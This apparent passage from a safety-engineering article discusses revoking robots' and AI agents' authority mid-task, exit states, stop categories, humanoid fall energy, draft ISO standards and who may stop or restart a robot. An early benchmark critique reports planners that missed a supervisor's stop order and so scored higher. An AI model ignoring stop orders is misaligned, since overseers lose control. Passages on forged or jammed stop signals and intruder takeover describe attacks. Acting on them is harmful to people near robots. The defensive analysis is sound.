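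The benchmark awards points for checking permissions, detecting changed conditions, checking versions and keeping a log. The winning planner has a component for each, so its high score is unsurprising. The other planners were simplified imitations of published designs, and the scenarios covered only five of the seven subjects. All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery, so that part of the test was too easy to separate them. The overall score does not measure force, distance from people or injuries, so a robot could make a dangerous movement and still score well if its rules allowed the movement and it kept good records.

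Following rules reduced completed tasks from about 89% to 70%, but part of this drop comes from how the benchmark scores tasks. In 25 scenarios, a supervisor intervened partway through, sometimes to order the robot to stop. The planner with the rule-enforcing layer obeyed every time and completed 52% of these tasks. Two of the other planners did not detect the supervisor and completed all of them. A robot that ignores an order to stop will finish more tasks, so a fair comparison would count an obeyed stop as a success if it was safe to stop at that moment.

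## Withdrawing permission from a robot in mid-task

A robot that obeys an order to stop mid-task can still hurt someone, depending on what it was doing at the time. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article for industrial engineers, therefore proposes that companies approve exit states for autonomous robots in advance. An exit state is a condition in which the robot can leave a task without creating a new danger. For the warehouse arm halfway through a lift, it might be "crate on the nearest clear surface, gripper empty, arm still".

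In software, an administrator who suspects that an intruder is using an account can usually revoke its access first and investigate later. This is easier in many systems because their operations are atomic, meaning they happen completely or not at all. If a bank transfer fails halfway, both accounts return to their earlier balances. Gill-Lakhowal points out that physical actions are not atomic. If a robot stops moving while it is pouring from a kettle, the water may keep flowing.

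Even in software, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, revocation cannot recall information that someone has already received, and what it can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. Revoking a robot's permission at the wrong moment can itself cause harm, whereas revoking access to a file too late only fails to prevent it.

The same paper describes a system in which several agents share a purchasing limit. Before each purchase, the system reserves part of the limit so that no other agent can use that part. A robot could similarly secure enough time for a movement before starting it. If a lift takes 40 seconds and the agent's token expires in 30, the agent should renew the token before the arm touches the crate. Few permissions would then expire mid-lift, although someone could still revoke one without warning.

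### Withdrawn authority, faults and hazards

Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault and from a hazard. Suppose a customer cancels an order while the arm is carrying the crate. The arm is working and nobody is near it, so it has time to put the crate down properly. If a sensor in the gripper fails instead, the arm still has permission to continue, but it may be unable to exit as usual because it can't tell how firmly it is holding the crate. If a packer reaches under the crate, the arm must stop at once, even though it still has permission and its hardware works.

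An arm that treated every canceled order as a hazard would brake hard many times a day and might eventually drop something. If it mistook a hazard for a canceled order, it would finish lowering the crate onto the packer's hand.

A safe action can also be unauthorized, as Gill-Lakhowal notes. After a task is cancelled, the robot's arm may still be moving at a safe speed and well away from people, so a run-time monitor would not detect a problem. The robot needs a separate check on whether it still has permission.

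The hardest case is revoking permission because an intruder has taken over the AI agent. Letting the agent finish the movement would give the intruder more time in control of the arm. A fallback program like the one in run-time assurance should take control immediately and carry out the exit within a fixed time.

Some machines already have usable exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions safety functions, fail positions (such as a valve that closes when it loses power), the batch-process standard ISA-88, and PackML, which the OPC Foundation describes as a standard model of the states an automated machine can be in. Packaging World's *How manufacturers are using PackML to reduce engineering time* counts 17 states, including "Starting" and "Held". Engineers still have to check that the existing states cover the new task, because "Held" is a good exit for a paused conveyor, but a robot could enter that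 state with a kettle tipped over a cup.

### Withdrawing permission at random moments

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. This can expose moments the designers forgot, such as the half second between the gripper closing and getting a firm hold.

A few random tests could easily miss a moment that short. If it lasts 0.5 seconds in a 20-second task, each test has a 2.5% chance of hitting it. The number of tests needed for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once is:

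n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.025) ≈ 119

Running all these tests with a real crate would be a lot of work, and none of them should involve a real patient. A company could run most of them in simulation and focus its tests of the real robot on moments when the load, grip or footing changes.

Gill-Lakhowal also wants a record of who approved each exit, what authority existed throughout the action, and how long a withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. If a gateway checks the agent's token only once a minute, a robot moving at 0.5 meters per second could travel 30 meters after someone revoked its permission.

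### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in what happens to the power.

| Category | Power to the motors | Arm holding a crate | Humanoid in mid-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | The brakes lock the joints; the gripper may or may not hold | It falls |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | It slows under control, then the brakes lock | It must first reach a position that is stable without power, such as sitting |
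| 2 | Stays on after the stop | The motors keep holding the crate | It stands and keeps balancing |

Category 0 works even if the software has failed. The standard requires emergency stops to be category 0 or 1, so the machine ends up without power. This makes sense for a lathe but is a problem for a robot that needs power to stay upright.

Suppose someone cuts the power to a 60-kilogram humanoid and its center of mass drops 0.8 meters as it falls. The energy released is its mass times the acceleration of gravity times the drop:

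E = m × g × h = 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

A 5-kilogram toolbox would have to fall more than nine meters to release as much energy. The floor and the robot's frame would absorb part of it, but the rest could still seriously injure a person underneath.

Speed limits do little about this. At 0.5 meters per second, the top speed that China's new standards suggest near people, the same robot has only ½ × 60 × 0.5² = 7.5 joules of kinetic energy from walking. Even at 1 meter per second, which Beijing Daily reports as the minimum stable walking speed that the standards expect of an unladen humanoid, it has 30 joules, and the fall releases more than 15 times as much.

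### Stopping a humanoid on its feet

Conventional safety engineering assumes that a machine becomes safe when it loses power, but a walking robot is safe only while its balancing software works. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, Siemens, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap".

Ding and colleagues built a test cell around a Unitree G1 EDU, with a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a certified safety controller that sends a stop signal over a wireless network. When the robot receives the signal, it stands still. They tentatively compare this to a category 1 stop, but a robot that stays powered to keep its balance fits category 2 better. They leave the classification open because it depends on whether and when the power goes off. A humanoid that knelt or sat down after stopping, and only then switched off its motors,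 would fit category 1 and would not fall over when its battery ran out.

Freezing immediately can make a humanoid fall too. If the stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues put the total response time at about 1.1 seconds, most of which is the time the robot takes to stop. A person walking toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second would cover almost 1.8 meters in that time, more than the 1.5-meter depth of the cell. The 1.1-second total assumes the usual wireless delay, and with the longest delay that the safety controller tolerates, it would be closer to 1.3 seconds.

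Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's connection 12 times, using four methods, such as unplugging a cable and switching off the wireless access point. The robot reached a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. By comparison, a conventional emergency stop that Siemens uses as a reference has an estimated one dangerous failure per 136 million hours. It achieves this by cutting the power with two heavy switches, a method the humanoid can't use.

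*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to Gill-Lakhowal's random test. The researchers simulated emergency stops at different moments in a task in which a G1 picks up an object at a conveyor, carries it away and puts it down. The stop was meant to make the robot stand upright with its arms in a set position. It ended in a fall or a collision at about 28% of the moments sampled evenly from simulated runs, and at about 35% of those from recordings of the real robot.

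In most of the failures, the robot's upper body hit something while its legs stood still. The stopping program did not account for the surroundings, so it could swing an arm into the conveyor. The risk was low during steady walking and peaked during picking and placing. A stop that first moved the arms clear of the conveyor would probably avoid many of these collisions, so the 28% mostly reflects a poor exit state and doesn't show that humanoids can't stop.

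Sun and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would be safe, so that the robot could stop before it was too late. On new recordings from the real robot, the network recognized 94% of the unsafe moments but also marked 30% of the safe ones as unsafe. With a stricter setting in simulation, it recognized more than 99% of the unsafe moments but raised a false alarm at 38% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that this detection rate satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of safety integrity level 2, a standard grade of reliability. That claim is too strong, because accuracy on simulated moments from one task doesn't establish how often the whole system will fail in use. Ding and colleagues, three of whom worked on both papers, later wrote that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

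### Standards for robots that must balance

ISO is drafting a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In mid-2026, it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text.

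According to the ISO proposal that began the work, existing standards were not enough. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO's working draft for other industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, also excludes balancing robots.

Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development of the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Before publication, ISO (2025) requires at least 75% of the voting members to approve the text as a draft international standard and again as a final draft. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that ISO had announced no publication date.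 The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so for more than a year manufacturers may have no dedicated ISO standard to use in showing that a walking robot is safe.

The draft also applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out household and medical robots, robots that a person steers continuously, and the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the revision of ISO 13482, covers personal and commercial service robots and was in its final approval phase in mid-2026. A third text, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots but was only a working draft. Different standards could therefore cover the same humanoid in a factory and in a hotel, even though it would fall over in the same way in both.

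### The right response depends on the task

The responses below are examples. They assume that nobody has tampered with the fallback program and that the robot can carry out its exit without a remote server.

| Task | Expired credential | Lost connection | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a load | Put it down on the nearest clear surface and accept no new work | Do the same if the robot's own sensors can find a clear surface; otherwise hold still and sound an alarm | Stop at once and keep holding the load |
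| Pouring hot water | Turn the spout upright and put the kettle down | Turn the spout upright and hold still | Turn the spout upright in one short movement, then stop |
| Walking | Go to a clear spot nearby, sit down and switch off the motors | Finish the step and stand | Finish the step, stand, then sit if there is room and switch off the motors |
| Supporting a patient | Finish the move to the bed or chair with staff present | Hold the patient steady and call staff | Stop moving but keep supporting the patient until staff take over |

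An expired credential leaves the most time to respond, because nothing is wrong with the robot or its surroundings. A lost connection may be caused by a dead access point or be the first sign of an attack, and the robot can no longer request help, so it should do less.

Pouring is awkward because the robot has to move after someone has pressed a button that is supposed to stop it. If the wrist has trapped someone's fingers, even a short movement could make the injury worse. A kettle with a spring-loaded valve would be safer, because the flow would stop as soon as the robot did.

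Redesigning the task in this way fits an approach that Liu and Liu (2026) propose for hospitals in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*. They argue that a robot needs more than competence to be given authority over a physical action. Staff must also be able to detect a likely failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and the possible harm must have a limit. If an action fails these tests, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse permission. For example, if staff could not safely interrupt a robot halfway through turning a patient in bed, the robot would not get permission to do it alone, however well it usually performed. Liu and Liu present this as a conceptual framework that still needs testing.

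Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, treat withdrawing a robot's authority and physically stopping it as separate actions. They give the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. When its authority is withdrawn, they propose that the robot switch to a restricted mode, slow down and bring the patient to a supported position. It would then ask a qualified person to take over, and make a controlled stop if nobody does so in time.

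This sequence is sensible for an expired credential. But Eide and Holt say that a collision or excessive force may require an immediate category 0 stop, whatever the robot is doing. If the robot is holding a patient, cutting its power could make it drop them, unless its joints lock mechanically. Eide and Holt have not tested the sequence or set time limits for its steps. They also leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws authority is a safety function and would therefore have to meet the same reliability requirements as a protective stop.

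### Who may stop a robot?

Anyone near an industrial machine may press its emergency stop, in line with the rule on essential functions in IEC 62443. People disagree about whether a machine should also accept stop commands from anyone over a network. The Vision 60 robot dog accepted them from anyone on its Wi-Fi.

A physical button limits misuse without a password. The person who presses it has to be near the robot, can usually see what it is doing, and stops only that robot. An unauthenticated remote stop could let a stranger stop 500 delivery robots at once, some of them in the middle of a road, or wait to stop a humanoid until it was on a staircase. Eide and Holt warn that attackers could also force dangerous stops indirectly, by falsifying the signals that a monitoring system relies on. The usual compromise is to let anyone use a local stop but require authentication for remote ones.

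Authentication may fail in an emergency, which is a fair objection to this compromise. A supervisor watching through a camera might see a robot dragging someone by the coat and find that her certificate has expired. A paired remote control with its own key would help, since it doesn't depend on a distant login server. The company should also have someone on site who can reach a stop button, because any remote stop can fail along with the network.

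A more fundamental objection is that attackers may not need a stop command. Ding and colleagues' humanoid stops whenever it loses its connection, so anyone who can unplug the access point or jam the radio signal can stop it. Letting the robot carry on without a connection would be worse, so any stop a stranger can cause should be gentle. A lost connection should lead only to the approved exit state, and no remote command, authenticated or not, should be able to cut a humanoid's power while it is standing.

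Authentication would be worth having even if every remote stop were that gentle. A jammer works only within radio range, while a forged command could reach a whole fleet from another country, and fifty robots standing safely in a hospital's corridors could still block a stretcher.

Letting anyone nearby stop a robot also has drawbacks. A thief could stop a delivery robot to steal a parcel, and a burglar could switch off a security robot. A locked compartment and an alarm would prevent much of the parcel theft. The burglar is a harder problem, but a security robot that only its owner can stop is dangerous to anyone it mistakes for a burglar, so it should also have a stop button that anyone can use.

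The button also has to be somewhere people can reach. If it is on a humanoid's back, a frightened person has to approach a machine that might fall on them, and a shopper won't know where to find it. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* lists both dynamic stability and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook. In a shop, buttons on the wall would help, and so would a robot that stops when anyone nearby shouts "stop". A television could trigger the robot's voice stop by accident, but if the stop is gentle, this would only be a nuisance.

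### Who may restart it?

Far fewer people should be able to restart a robot than to stop it. In Ding and colleagues' cell, the robot stays stopped until an operator clears the area or releases the emergency stop button, and then confirms the restart on a control panel. A robot that stops because it has lost its credentials or connection should also wait for an operator to confirm the restart. If a login server came back after an outage and every robot in a warehouse immediately resumed work, people who had walked in among them could get hurt.

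A restart needs authority over the task and a view of the robot, and one person may not have both. A remote operator may have a valid credential but be unable to see a technician kneeling behind the arm, while a cleaner beside the arm can see the technician but may not know why the robot stopped. For a robot that could injure someone, a sensible rule would require both an authenticated request and confirmation from someone physically present.

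A robot stopped in mid-task shouldn't simply resume its old command. Ding and colleagues note that interrupting a robot while it is handling an object may leave the object in an uncertain position. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends keeping a record of any request whose outcome is unknown, so that later decisions can take into account effects that may already have occurred. For example, a robot that stopped while pouring should check how full the cup is before it pours again.

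The reason for the stop should determine how much checking is needed before the robot restarts. If a visitor pressed the button by mistake, a look around may be enough. If the robot's behavior had drifted or an intruder had controlled it, Eide and Holt's recovery process is more appropriate. At first, a person confirms each important action before the robot carries it out. The robot then works under full supervision for a trial period, and an audit has to establish what went wrong and whether the repair worked. If the company had revoked the robot's authorization completely, the robot would also need a new certification. This process is slow, but Eide and Holt argue that there has to be some way to restore permission, because operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

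During maintenance, workers may padlock a machine's power off, which is called lockout. SHRM's *Robotic systems compel OSHA to consider revising lockout/tagout standard* notes that this is not always practical with robots, especially if they lose their calibration when the power is cut. A technician working on a humanoid would have to hang it from a stand or lay it down before cutting the power. Afterward, the robot should check its joint positions before it tries to stand, and the technician should be out of its reach.
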